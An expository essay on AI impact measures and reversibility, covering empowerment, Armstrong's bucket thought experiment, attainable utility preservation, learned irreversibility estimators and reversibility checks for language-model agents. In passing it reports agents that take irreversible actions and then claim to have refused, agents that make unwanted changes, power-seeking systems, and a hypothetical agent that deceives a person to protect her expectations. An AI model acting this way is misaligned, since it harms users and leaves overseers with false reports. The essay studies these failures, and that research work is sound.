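
empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's actions, S′ is its later sensor reading, and I is the number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. The "max" is taken over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. Empowerment measures the agent's potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it.

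If nothing depends on chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can cause and its sensors can tell apart. Extra ways to cause the same outcome don't increase it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. Its empowerment is one bit, the same as if it had only two actions with different effects.

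In the first model of the room, a robot with enough time can reach any of the 20 states, so its empowerment is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Smashing the vase halves the number of reachable states, which lowers empowerment by 1 bit. Smashing the radio leaves only two reachable states, which lowers it by about 3.3 bits. In the model that records the vase's position, the two losses swap, as they do for relative reachability.

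Using a logarithm solves one problem by giving equal weight to each vase the robot breaks. If each of a hundred vases is either whole or broken, every break loses one bit, from the first to the hundredth.

Empowerment, however, doesn't depend on which states the agent can reach. With two vases, a robot that has broken only the first can still choose whether to break the second, so it has one bit of empowerment. A robot that has broken only the second also has one bit, even if the second vase was priceless and the first came from a supermarket. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could replace one reachable state with another without lowering its empowerment. Relative reachability does penalize such a swap. If only the second vase is broken in the reference state and only the first is broken in the current state, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty is the same if the two states are reversed,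 so it doesn't reflect which vase was priceless either.

The choice of sensor matters in the same way as the choice of states. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe it. A sensor that can't detect radio stations merges all nine into one cell. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using a sensor that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

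*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a robot trying to maximise a person's empowerment can end up blocking the person's goals. In the paper's example, the person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. Under one policy, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they have. Only 13 histories are then possible, because the person can move to one of four goals at one of three times or never move. The empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits.

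A robot that maximises empowerment therefore gives the person a board of useless switches and prevents them from achieving anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that "human goals are few and coarse" compared with the environments in which people pursue them, so most of the differences a person could make don't matter to any goal. A sensor that ignored the switches would reverse the result, but only a designer who already knew the switches were useless would choose it. The other measure they examine is how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they pursued it. The helpful policy scores higher on this measure, provided the list contains the right goals.

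## Can reversibility be defined without knowing what is valued?

The measures of loss gave sensible results only after somebody had picked suitable states, sensors or goals. Researchers had hoped for a measure that needed fewer such choices. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna described work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general rule such as "have little impact" might be easier to write down. If the rule didn't mention preferences, an agent could follow it before anyone had worked out what people prefer. Researchers call such a measure *value-agnostic*.

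### A bucket of water beside a pool

A thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that no such measure can work. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the near edge, and its water has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Whether the robot could undo the kick depends on why the water matters:

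| What the water is for | What counts as being back | Undoing the kick |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Roughly the same quantity | Easy: dip the bucket in the pool |
| An industrial process | The same balance of salts | Possible, with a lot of difficult work |
| A widow's keepsake, from her husband's last bath | The same molecules | Impossible |

Each row is one interpretation of what is valued, with its own rule for which states count as the same. From top to bottom, the cells (the sets of states that count as the same) are split into smaller ones, which can make the kick harder to undo but never easier. The robot cannot tell from the bucket which row applies.

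The argument against a value-agnostic measure has four premises:

1. The bucket, the water and the pool can be physically alike in two cases.
2. In one case the robot should leave the bucket alone, while in the other it may kick it, or even ought to.
3. The only thing that makes the difference is what people want.
4. The robot can't escape by refusing every action that might matter to someone, because it would then do nothing at all.

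A measure calculated only from the bucket, the water and the pool gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Any usable measure therefore needs some information about human preferences.

The first premise allows for some differences between the two worlds, one of which contains a widow who remembers the bath. A robot with a complete description of her brain might work out what she wants, but it would then be using information about preferences, as the conclusion requires.

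Alex Turner, a researcher who had proposed his own impact measure, challenged the fourth premise almost immediately. He commented that the robot would walk around the bucket and that there was no real risk in not kicking it. Armstrong agreed in the case of the pool but added that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or something like it. For any action, some *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, would rate the result as a huge and permanent loss. An agent that avoided all such losses could never act.

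Armstrong had put the point more starkly in an earlier post, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. In its opening story, an AI system has four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and its developers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Most people would call the war the high-impact outcome, but it has no impact under a utility function that assigns an astronomical loss to a yellow light in that room during that hour and ignores everything else. Doing nothing isn't safe either, since a function that heavily discounts the future makes any delay a disaster. No policy satisfies every possible utility function, so someone has to decide which ones to disregard.

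One commenter objected that this resembles a "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no method works in every possible case. Programming-language researchers face many such theorems and still usually get decent results. An AI system with sensible concepts would probably never consider the yellow-light function. The reply was that somebody then has to define "sensible", which is what the post had argued for. The commenter has a point, because nobody needs to write the definition if the system's own concepts leave out the absurd functions. But the widow's wish isn't absurd, and a system that understands chemistry very well could leave it out too.

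### Adjusting the weights

Krakovna, who comments as "Vika", replied to Armstrong that a designer can adjust two kinds of weight. The first is the weight of the whole penalty relative to the task. If the robot is going to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer sets this weight low, and the robot runs through the pool. Impact measures subtract a penalty from the reward, instead of forbidding irreversible actions, to allow this kind of trade-off.

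This deals with the fire but can't protect the widow. Let G be what the robot gains by taking the shortcut, D the measured impact of the kick and λ the weight. The robot kicks the bucket if

G > λD

A fire raises G, but an ordinary bucket and the widow's bucket have the same G, and a value-agnostic measure gives them the same D. If G is 2 and D is 1, both buckets go into the pool at any weight below 2, and neither does at any weight above 2.

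Choosing λ is also a decision about values, and people may make it badly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner compared λ to a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. Even if designers had the right measure, he expected competing firms to keep turning the knob up a little until somebody turned it too far.

Krakovna also suggested weighting the states the agent can reach, or the goals it can achieve. The widow's bucket can then have a larger D than an ordinary one. Krakovna accepted that this solves the problem by supplying the information that, according to the argument, is missing. She thought an impact measure could depend on values, provided that it needs less input about preferences than learning human values in general. Armstrong replied that they fully agreed.

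### Letting predictions decide

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Armstrong's post, tried to do without preferences altogether. He argued that people treat two situations as different when the difference will have important consequences later. Suppose somebody is going to pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. A robot that can predict the explosion has a reason to treat two buckets of water differently even if they look the same, but it has no such reason if the water is going into the pool anyway.

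To make this exact, Hobson proposed a way to pick out the differences worth tracking without asking anyone what matters, which was to rank descriptions by how well they support prediction. A description is good if all the situations that fit it still form a compact, simply described group after time has passed. For a box of sand that someone is shaking, the total mass and average speed are good descriptions, and a scrambled code calculated from the position of a single atom is a terrible one. For a solar system, total energy is perfect because it never changes. The positions of the few massive bodies are useful for a long time, while the speeds of random dust specks are soon of little use.

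His test of reversibility gives the robot an hour to act, followed by an hour in which something could undo the action. The robot doesn't have to undo it itself; a person might press a "reverse" button. An action is reversible if some available response in the second hour would leave all the good descriptions approximately as they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Many good descriptions include the level of radiation in the atmosphere, so the robot may tip the bucket only if no reactor blows up as a result.

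Hobson also offered a rougher rule, that the robot shouldn't knowably affect large amounts of energy. It would be allowed to shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the new order turned out to have enormous effects, because it couldn't predict them. But it wouldn't be allowed to twitch its elbow in the exact way it had calculated would cause a hurricane.

Armstrong replied that people may treat physically different outcomes as equivalent and physically similar ones as different. Someone who needs a liquid of any kind will be happy to find purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, although it is chemically very different from water. Someone who kept the bathwater will not accept any change to it, even though replacing it with fresh water would make almost no difference to a physicist's predictions.

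Prediction works well for the industrial bucket, where the wrong salts ruin the process, but fails for the keepsake. If the widow finds out, her grief is a foreseeable consequence, but it involves very little energy, so the robot needs to know that grief matters more than, say, a rockfall on an empty mountain. If the robot refills the bucket before she comes back, she may never find out, and then there is hardly any later difference to predict. Hobson considered his proposal a sketch and said he would be unsurprised if it led to a working method, or if it didn't.

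### Reading preferences off the world

The robot might learn about people's preferences without asking anyone. In a comment, Michael Cohen suggested that it look for high-level features of the world that people seem to be trying to influence in simple ways, and avoid irreversible changes to those. For example, people try to keep buildings upright and floors dry, but they don't try to control the individual molecules in air currents.

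A related idea uses the present state of the world as evidence. Rohin Shah and colleagues published a method in 2019 called *reward learning by simulating the past*. People have been acting on their surroundings for a long time before a robot arrives, so what it finds there partly reflects what they want. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care to walk around it. The method asks which preferences would make the observed state likely:

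P(preferences | state) ∝ P(state | preferences) × P(preferences)

Suppose a bucket has stood beside the pool for 30 days. If nobody cares about it, there is a 10% chance each day that a passer-by knocks it over. If somebody does care, people are more careful and the chance is 1%. The probability that it would still be standing after 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, in the first case and 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, in the second. If one bucket in twenty matters to someone, the robot should raise its estimate of the probability that this one does from 5% to about 48%.

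In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna cited Shah's method as a measure that uses human preferences but needs no input from people beyond the starting state. Because it uses those preferences, it isn't a counterexample to Armstrong's conclusion, but it shows that some of the required information may be easy to obtain.

The standing bucket is evidence that somebody wants it left alone, but the robot can't learn the sameness relation from it. A full bucket is just as likely to be there whether it holds the widow's bathwater or water for putting out fires, in which case a refill would be fine. If her husband died yesterday, 30 days of careful walking are no evidence about her wishes. Circumstances can also mislead the robot. It would kick the keepsake into the pool if it followed another commenter's sensible rule of thumb, that people wouldn't expect something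 precious to stand unsupervised, in a cheap-looking container, in somebody's way.

### Replacing states with goals

Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people call an event a big deal because it changes their ability to get what they want, and that how much the world changes is a separate question.

The quantity he has in mind is *attainable utility*, the best average score for a goal u that an agent can achieve from state s:

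A(u, s) = max_π E[score for u, starting from s and following π]

Undiscounted reachability is the special case of attainable utility in which the goal is to reach a particular state. The kick barely changes the widow's attainable utility if she only wants water for mopping the floor, but if she wants to keep the bathwater, the kick lowers her attainable utility and nothing the robot does afterwards can raise it again.

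Three thought experiments support the theory. In the first, a reader imagines receiving a $20,000 bonus, then imagines the same thing with no idea what anything is made of. TurnTrout predicts that the bonus feels equally important both times. If the feeling were a response to the detailed state of the world, it should change with the reader's view of what the world consists of. This is a convincing argument against theories based on very fine states, such as arrangements of quarks. But the reader has a concept of money in both versions, and a coarse model that recorded only bank balances would also represent the same change in each. The example therefore leaves open whether a well-chosen coarse state would do as well as attainable utility.

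TurnTrout also considers a person who reads a physics book, concludes that there are only particles and begins to doubt that love can exist. He argues that her sense of what is important shouldn't change under a theory with a fixed ontology, but should become very uncertain under the attainable-utility theory, because she no longer knows what she wants to attain. He reports that he went through such a crisis himself, didn't know what was a big deal while it lasted, and returned to normal afterwards. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the prediction is plausible. Someone who thought in terms of coarse states would presumably be just as confused, because she wouldn't know which differences those states should preserve.

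In the last case, something jumbles stars that nobody can ever reach. This changes the state of the universe enormously but doesn't matter to us. In an exchange with Rohin Shah, Turner compared rotating a vast, inaccessible shell of the universe with ruining the planet. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum impact score, because the old arrangement of stars can never occur again. Attainable utility ranks ruining the planet as far worse than the rotation.

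Ricardo Meneghin disputed this in the comments on TurnTrout's post. He wrote that no real agent calculates the distance between two complete descriptions of the universe. A useful agent ignores the air it displaces and pays close attention to people, so its own representation of the world provides a good impact measure "for free". This probably works for stars and air, but it is less promising for the bucket, because a robot crossing a pool needs to represent an obstacle's size and weight but doesn't need to represent that the water is a keepsake.

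In the star example, attainable utility gives the expected answer only because the assumed goals don't mention distant stars. If an astronomer cares about the old arrangement for its own sake, the best score available to her falls when the stars move, so the event has a high impact on her. This dependence on goals isn't a weakness in an account of why people find things important, since people do have goals. But the theory is harder to apply for an agent that doesn't know those goals.

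### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner separates the theory from a method for building agents, *attainable utility preservation*. He explained it on AXRP. The designer gives the agent an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, and subtracts a penalty for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for an action a in state s is

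(1/n) × Σᵢ |Q(uᵢ; s, a) − Q(uᵢ; s, nothing)|

where Q is the best average score for the goal uᵢ if the agent starts with that action. Gains in ability count as well as losses. In the first experiments the extra goals were random scores over the states of a small grid, and the agent learned to take the longer path instead of shoving a box irretrievably into a corner.

Nobody had told this agent that boxes matter. The hope was that by staying able to do many random things, an agent would also stay able to do the right thing, more or less by accident. Turner's informal reason is that abilities tend to be gained or lost together. An agent that dies can achieve none of its possible goals, and one that becomes faster can probably do better at most of them. He said that when he wrote the paper in 2019, he could not formally explain why this worked.

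With the bucket, the result depends on which goals are in the set. Suppose that each goal has a best possible score of 1, and that the robot would lose a little of it by refilling the bucket and a lot by restoring the salts:

| Goals in the set | Best score without the kick | Best score after the kick | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of water | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Balance of salts | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
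| Original molecules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0.53 on average | 0.47 |

Armstrong made this objection to Turner. The robot may needlessly preserve a bucket or kick one that it should have preserved, depending on which functions the random selection includes.

Cohen thought the method might do better than that. For most goals the particular atoms don't matter, so the loss from the kick is roughly the resources needed to recreate the contents. An expensive salt mixture would therefore produce a larger penalty than a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. Cohen was unsure whether the method behaves this way. If it does, it gets both the industrial bucket and the ordinary one right, but it would treat the bathwater as an ordinary bucket, because it takes almost nothing to replace it with water of the same kind.

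### A representation that can express the right values

Turner also claimed that his approach avoids questions of ontology, which is partly true. A representation is *consistent* with a person's values if it never puts two situations that she values differently into one cell. For someone who wants a vase in the room and doesn't care about its colour, the coarsest consistent representation has two states, "vase" and "no vase". Splitting "vase" into "green vase" and "blue vase" changes neither the agent's best score nor the penalty, provided that the goal gives both the same score. A measure that counts single states can change after such a split, as the radio with nine stations showed, although Krakovna noted that a reachability measure could avoid this by checking whether the agent can reach *sets* of states, such as "a vase of either colour".

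The main objection to the claim, which Krakovna stated under Armstrong's post, is that the measure stays the same only among representations that are consistent with the true values. If the robot's model has a single state for "full bucket beside the pool", every goal the model can express gives the widow's bucket and an ordinary one the same score, so the penalty for kicking either is the same whichever goals the designer selects. To find out whether a representation is consistent, the designer has to compare it with the true values, which a value-agnostic method by definition doesn't have. The method may therefore work with a good representation, but nobody using it can know that they have one.

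Armstrong called this an excellent summary of his own objection. Turner called it very cogent, and said a deeper disagreement remained about what an impact measure needs to achieve. Turner sets much the same condition in a note to his own post, where he writes that an ontology can't treat everything as a single state, but is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about".

One option is to use the finest representation available, which can express almost any values. But Krakovna has argued that most of the variation in random goals' scores would then come from irrelevant factors such as the positions of air molecules.

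A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose a state records whether a vase is whole or broken and which of m arrangements the air is in. The agent can arrange the air as it likes but can't mend the vase. A random goal gives every state an independent score between 0 and 1, and the agent needs to reach only the best state it can. The highest of n such scores is n/(n + 1) on average. Breaking the vase cuts the number of reachable states from 2m to m, so the average loss is

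2m/(2m + 1) − m/(m + 1) = m/((2m + 1)(m + 1))

| Arrangements of the air | Average loss from breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 |

With enough arrangements, there is nearly always a state with a broken vase that suits the goal almost perfectly. Relative reachability would give a loss of 0.5 in every row, because it depends on how many states can still be reached, not on how good the best one is. The designer could multiply the penalty by a thousand, but the agent would then be as reluctant to seal a vent as to break the vase if sealing it made half the air arrangements unreachable, because both actions cut the number of reachable states from 2m to m.

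### Observations and power

Turner answers that outside simple grid worlds, the random goals should be about what the agent observes. An agent whose camera can't detect individual molecules would then have no goals about them. In the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he gave the example of a wall that somebody permanently paints yellow. A random goal might reward blue pixels in the camera image, but the agent can look at another part of the room, so its best score hardly changes and the painting counts as a small event.

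This merges states that look alike, so it ignores differences in air molecules, but it also ignores the difference between the widow's keepsake bathwater and ordinary water. After the robot kicks over the bucket and refills it from the pool, its camera shows the same image as before. Every goal about camera images is still just as achievable, even though the widow has lost the bathwater.

Turner would say that this misses the purpose of the method. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that take control away from people, and he thinks the content of the goals hardly matters there. He uses *power* to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A system that seizes a large share of the world's computers becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, even a trivial one about blue pixels, so the penalty is large for nearly any set of goals used to calculate it. An agent with this penalty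 should avoid catastrophes caused by grabbing power, and people can then correct its smaller mistakes.

Some experiments support using uninformative goals. Turner told AXRP that in later experiments in larger environments, a single goal generated without information about what mattered was enough for good performance. The agent sometimes did better at its task than an agent with no penalty. Designers may therefore not need many goals, or carefully chosen ones, in worlds of that kind, but these results don't show what happens when two things look the same and only one is valuable.

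A method that only prevents catastrophes also has limited uses. One participant in the pessimism discussion pointed out that people can't safely ask an AI system with only this protection to invent a better widget, because it may still do serious damage short of a catastrophe. They would have to reserve it for tasks important enough to justify that risk.

The agent's abilities also differ from people's. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, observed that when a robot breaks his vase, the problem is that *he* can no longer put it on his table, while the penalty measures what the robot can no longer do. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's, and that if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, this limits how much they lose. He granted that a robot's abilities can differ from its owner's, since it might drink more coffee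 per minute.

Measuring people's own attainable utility would solve this problem but create another. John Wentworth, commenting on TurnTrout's post, pointed out that people's goals refer to things in their world models, and some of those things may not exist. A person who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If an agent preserves how well she *expects* to be able to do, it can succeed by deceiving her. If it tries to preserve how well she can really do, there is no real ghost happiness to preserve. Turner agreed and gave a worse example. Someone is about to realize that she is driving towards a cliff, which would lower her estimate of what she can attain, so an agent that protected the estimate would distract her. He concluded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective. This version therefore still depends on an ontology, the person's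 own.

### What counts as doing nothing

Even with random goals, the designer supplies one piece of information by choosing inaction as the standard of comparison. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that the agent learns a little from this choice about what people want, namely that doing nothing would be acceptable.

Comparing plans with inaction matters because people also use up options. When somebody eats a piece of sushi from a conveyor belt, nobody can do anything else with it. An agent that only tried to keep options open would take the sushi away first. If the agent compares its plans with inaction, it has no reason to interfere, because the sushi would be eaten even if it did nothing.

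But inaction can be defined in different ways. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Turner's method compares each action with doing nothing *from that moment on*. Once the door is open, doing nothing means that the vase breaks, so the method penalizes the agent for saving it. If each action is instead compared with never having acted at all, the agent will shut the door, but it may also cancel the benefits of its work, as in Filan's example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

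A designer would like the agent to prevent what the wind does but accept what people do with a cure. Turner admitted that his method can't distinguish the two and that he didn't know how to fix this. Filan suggested working out which things in the environment are agents whose choices deserve respect. That might well help, but deciding whose choices deserve respect requires a value judgment that doesn't follow from the physics of wind and people.

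### How much information is enough

By 2021 Krakovna thought that probably no measure could be both value-agnostic and useful. She told AXRP that preferences could enter through the representation, the weights on different options, or both. Shah had described the difficulty as a conflict between three aims: independence from human values, prevention of every catastrophe, and an AI system that can still do useful work. He thought impact measures clearly aimed at the first two and usually did little to address the third. Turner, who resisted this pessimism longest, still maintained in 2019 that the approach he found most promising did not need progress in learning human values, but by 2021 he was less hopeful about using impact measures to make very powerful systems safe.

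Most of those who accept that some information is needed agree that it doesn't have to be a full account of human values. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* argues that people who disagree deeply about morality still agree that a cautious robot shouldn't smash vases and needn't worry about the convection currents in the room. A description of what they agree on would be compatible with many sets of values, so it must be easier to give than a description of any one set.

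Mistakes about what is valued may also do less harm when an agent preserves options instead of maximising. Matthew Barnett made this point in reply to a commenter on TurnTrout's post who thought the agent would need a detailed understanding of human values and ontology. If an agent *maximises* a slightly wrong utility function, the result might be catastrophic. If it only has to remain *able* to satisfy a slightly wrong one, it will often remain able to satisfy the right one too. The experiments with random goals support his argument, but only in the worlds the researchers tested.

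Sceptics reply that this may save little human input. A participant in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* expected that a workable measure would need a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. Providing that representation might take as much human input as learning people's values, in which case the designer could use the values directly and drop the impact measure. Another participant saw this need as an opportunity to ask people how different two scenarios are, instead of which is better, and train an ontology on the answers. Nobody in that discussion had measured which kind of question takes fewer answers.

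More recent work has largely stopped trying to define reversibility without information about what is valued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and *Task Success Is Not Enough*, both from 2026, let the designer or the user state which changes matter. This is more practical than deriving those changes from the structure of the world.

Shared human judgment works well for vases and air currents, and a designer could probably supply much of it in advance, but it isn't enough for the bathwater. Most people would agree that the robot shouldn't destroy a widow's keepsake, but they couldn't tell by looking at the bucket that the bathwater was one. Only the widow could tell the robot, which would have to ask her before it reached the pool.

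## How AI agents judge what can be undone

Even if the widow tells the robot what she wants, it still has to work out which of those things it could restore. The planning definitions assume a complete and correct model, but a robot has only what its sensors, training and instructions provide. Much of the early research comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of the physics of the surroundings, and that these agents normally lack a good enough model. Researchers therefore tried to estimate reversibility directly from an agent's experience.

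### Learning the way back

A robot practising a task usually has to start each attempt from the same position, and a person often has to put everything back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained the robot to do this itself. A *forward policy* attempts the task, then a *reset policy* tries to return to the start. Before each forward action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If this estimate, Q, is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

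If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, Q is its estimated probability of success. This resembles undiscounted reachability, except that reachability assumes the best possible policy, while Q depends on what the robot can do now. A robot that hasn't learned to pick up blocks treats dropping one as irreversible. As the robot improves, the program allows more actions, even though the room is the same.

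When the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program classifies the state as irreversible and requests a "hard" reset from a person. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that these failures don't prove the state is irreversible, since a better policy might have succeeded.

The method reduced hard resets in three simulated tasks. On a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced them by 78% without increasing the number of steps to solve the task. An arm that pushed a puck, and could knock it out of reach, eventually earned the same reward as an arm trained in the usual way, with half the hard resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as one trained in the usual way and ended with a substantially higher reward.

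These agents used the simulator's record of positions and speeds, and the designers chose what counted as returning to the start. For the runner, this meant standing upright near the starting point. A real robot would have to infer from noisy sensors whether it had returned. Eysenbach and colleagues joke that they have succeeded if the robot can't distinguish the state it started in from the one it ended in.

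The agent also can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed a hard reset from that state or a similar one. Since the method treats all hard resets as equally bad, it penalizes the robot no more for breaking a wine glass than for pushing a block out of reach.

### A number that rises with time

Most people can tell when a film of a breaking vase is running backwards. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to use the same kind of clue. The network gives each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. In one version, training maximises

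average of (h(next) − h(now)) − λ × average of (h(next) − h(now))²

The first part rewards a rise in h, and the second keeps the changes from growing without limit, with λ setting how strongly. The rise in h after an action then measures how irreversible the action was.

In one experiment, an agent moved at random on a 7 × 7 grid and destroyed any vase it walked into. The network learned a function h that stayed level while the agent moved and rose by about the same amount each time it broke a vase. Breaking a hundred vases therefore counts about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas relative reachability adds almost nothing after the first few. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. It could fall again if the agent managed to move the box away, so a rise suggests that a move can't be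 undone but doesn't prove it.

The random movement was deliberate. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, would teach the network the wrong direction of time. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that each state records only whether a pot is whole or broken, that a pot breaks in a fraction p of the recorded steps, and that somebody mends one in a fraction q. Maximising the expression above gives

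h(broken) − h(whole) = (1/2λ) × (p − q)/(p + q)

| Where the records come from | Breakages for each repair | (p − q)/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|
| A clumsy agent that never mends pots | No repairs | 1 |
| A household that mends some of its pots | 2 | 0.33 |
| A repair shop | 1 in 9 | −0.8 |

Rahaman and colleagues propose a penalty for any action that raises h. An agent using an h learned in the repair shop would be penalized for mending a pot but not for breaking one.

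The formula also shows that h reflects how often people or agents undo a change, which may differ from whether they could. Breaking a pot still gets the full score of 1 if there is glue in a drawer but nobody in the records uses it. Random movement avoids the repair shop's error, but a random agent will hardly ever mend a pot that a skilled one could. An irreversible change can also be mistaken for a reversible one, because two states may have the same h even if no path connects them.

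What the network learns depends on what the state includes. With random noise added to the grid, h still jumped clearly each time a vase broke. Adding a clock made h rise steadily as time passed, so even harmless steps looked slightly irreversible.

Leaving information out can also make a process look irreversible. A film of a frictionless pendulum looks equally natural in both directions, so h stays constant. With friction, h changes as the swings get smaller. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to partial observation, because the state doesn't track the microscopic processes that cause the friction. Treating the pendulum's loss of energy as irreversible is sensible, since the energy has gone into the motion of molecules and nobody can return it to the swing. But a robot could make the same inference about a ball that rolls behind a sofa if its camera never shows the ball coming back,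 even though the robot could reach behind the sofa.

### Guessing which came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a network to put two observations from a record of an agent's experience in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible sequence of actions probably separates them. For example, a vase is whole before it is broken, but an agent may stand by the window before or after it stands by the door. The record already contains the correct order, so nobody has to label which actions are reversible.

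As with h, the estimate depends on how the agent behaved. If every record ends with somebody switching off the lamp, "on" always comes before "off", so switching it off looks irreversible. The estimate also depends on the observations. If the camera shows the clerk's original letter and her photocopy as identical images, the network does no better than chance at predicting which came first, so replacing one with the other looks reversible. If every image includes a clock, the order is always obvious and every action looks irreversible.

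*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using a fixed time window, which misses returns that take longer, and for applying the same threshold to every situation. The paper's alternative keeps a running estimate from experience and adds an explicit rollback. The designer can lengthen the horizon without retraining the agent, but still has to decide how long a return may take.

### Agents that use language models

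More recent agents, built on language models, act by calling *tools*, such as a command that deletes a file or books a flight. Their training text covers the fact that deletion can be permanent, so they don't have to delete a file to learn this. But they often lack information about the particular computer or company they are working with.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In some tasks the agent can see the problem from the instructions and tool descriptions, and in others only after it starts using the tools. In one kind of failure, the agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. *WorldBench* (2026) checks whether agents complete a task and leave the rest of the workspace unchanged. The best model scores no more than 50% on a measure that requires both, and agents that find the right file still make unwanted changes to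 neighbouring ones. Neither result shows how well agents judge reversibility, since an agent may recognise that an action is permanent and take it anyway.

One remedy is to have the agent look for mistakes in an action before taking it. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm that it is right. Their agent predicts what each state-changing action will do, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests them with actions that change nothing. It proceeds only if the tests rule out every objection. The procedure outperformed stronger baselines, but it depends on the agent thinking of the right objection.

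*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) moves the judgment out of the language model. A person writes an ontology for each domain, listing which tools affect which things and which tools undo those effects. Before each state-changing call, a program searches the ontology for a way to undo the call and scores it from 0 to 1. Suppose the person is 95% confident that cancelling undoes a booking and counts the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.2. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, below the threshold of 0.80, so the program refuses the booking. If the person had counted the fee as a loss of 0.1, the score would have been 0.855 and the program would have allowed the booking. A sequence gets the lowest score among its steps.

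Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain:

| Model and domain | Reward without the check | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|
| llama-3.1-8b, airline | 0.291 | 0.473 |
| qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.541 |
| gpt-oss-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.213 |

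The check mostly helped weaker models with airline tasks and often hurt the stronger ones. The reward only measures task success, not how much harm the check prevented, and some of the gains may come from blocking more actions in general. The check also depends on the list being complete. If the author leaves out an inverse, the program refuses an action that the agent could have undone, much as the clerk was wrong about the fire because she didn't know about her colleague's photocopy.

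*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. A change counts as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with the help of an AI system, 75 of his ratings matched the existing ones, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have observed the change. Because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved suggestions in batches, his review can't establish how often independent reviewers would agree.

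The researchers also replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a reversibility check would have required approval. In 29 of these runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. One version of the check treats any website visit after an agent has read data as a possible leak, which nobody can undo. It would have required approval before all 29 actions. When the researchers treated website visits as ordinary reading, the number fell to 18, although the recorded actions were the same.

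### Rolling back an agent's work

An agent has less need to predict reversibility if its designers have given it a reliable undo, but few designers have. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works and reports that undoing effects outside the agent is even rarer.

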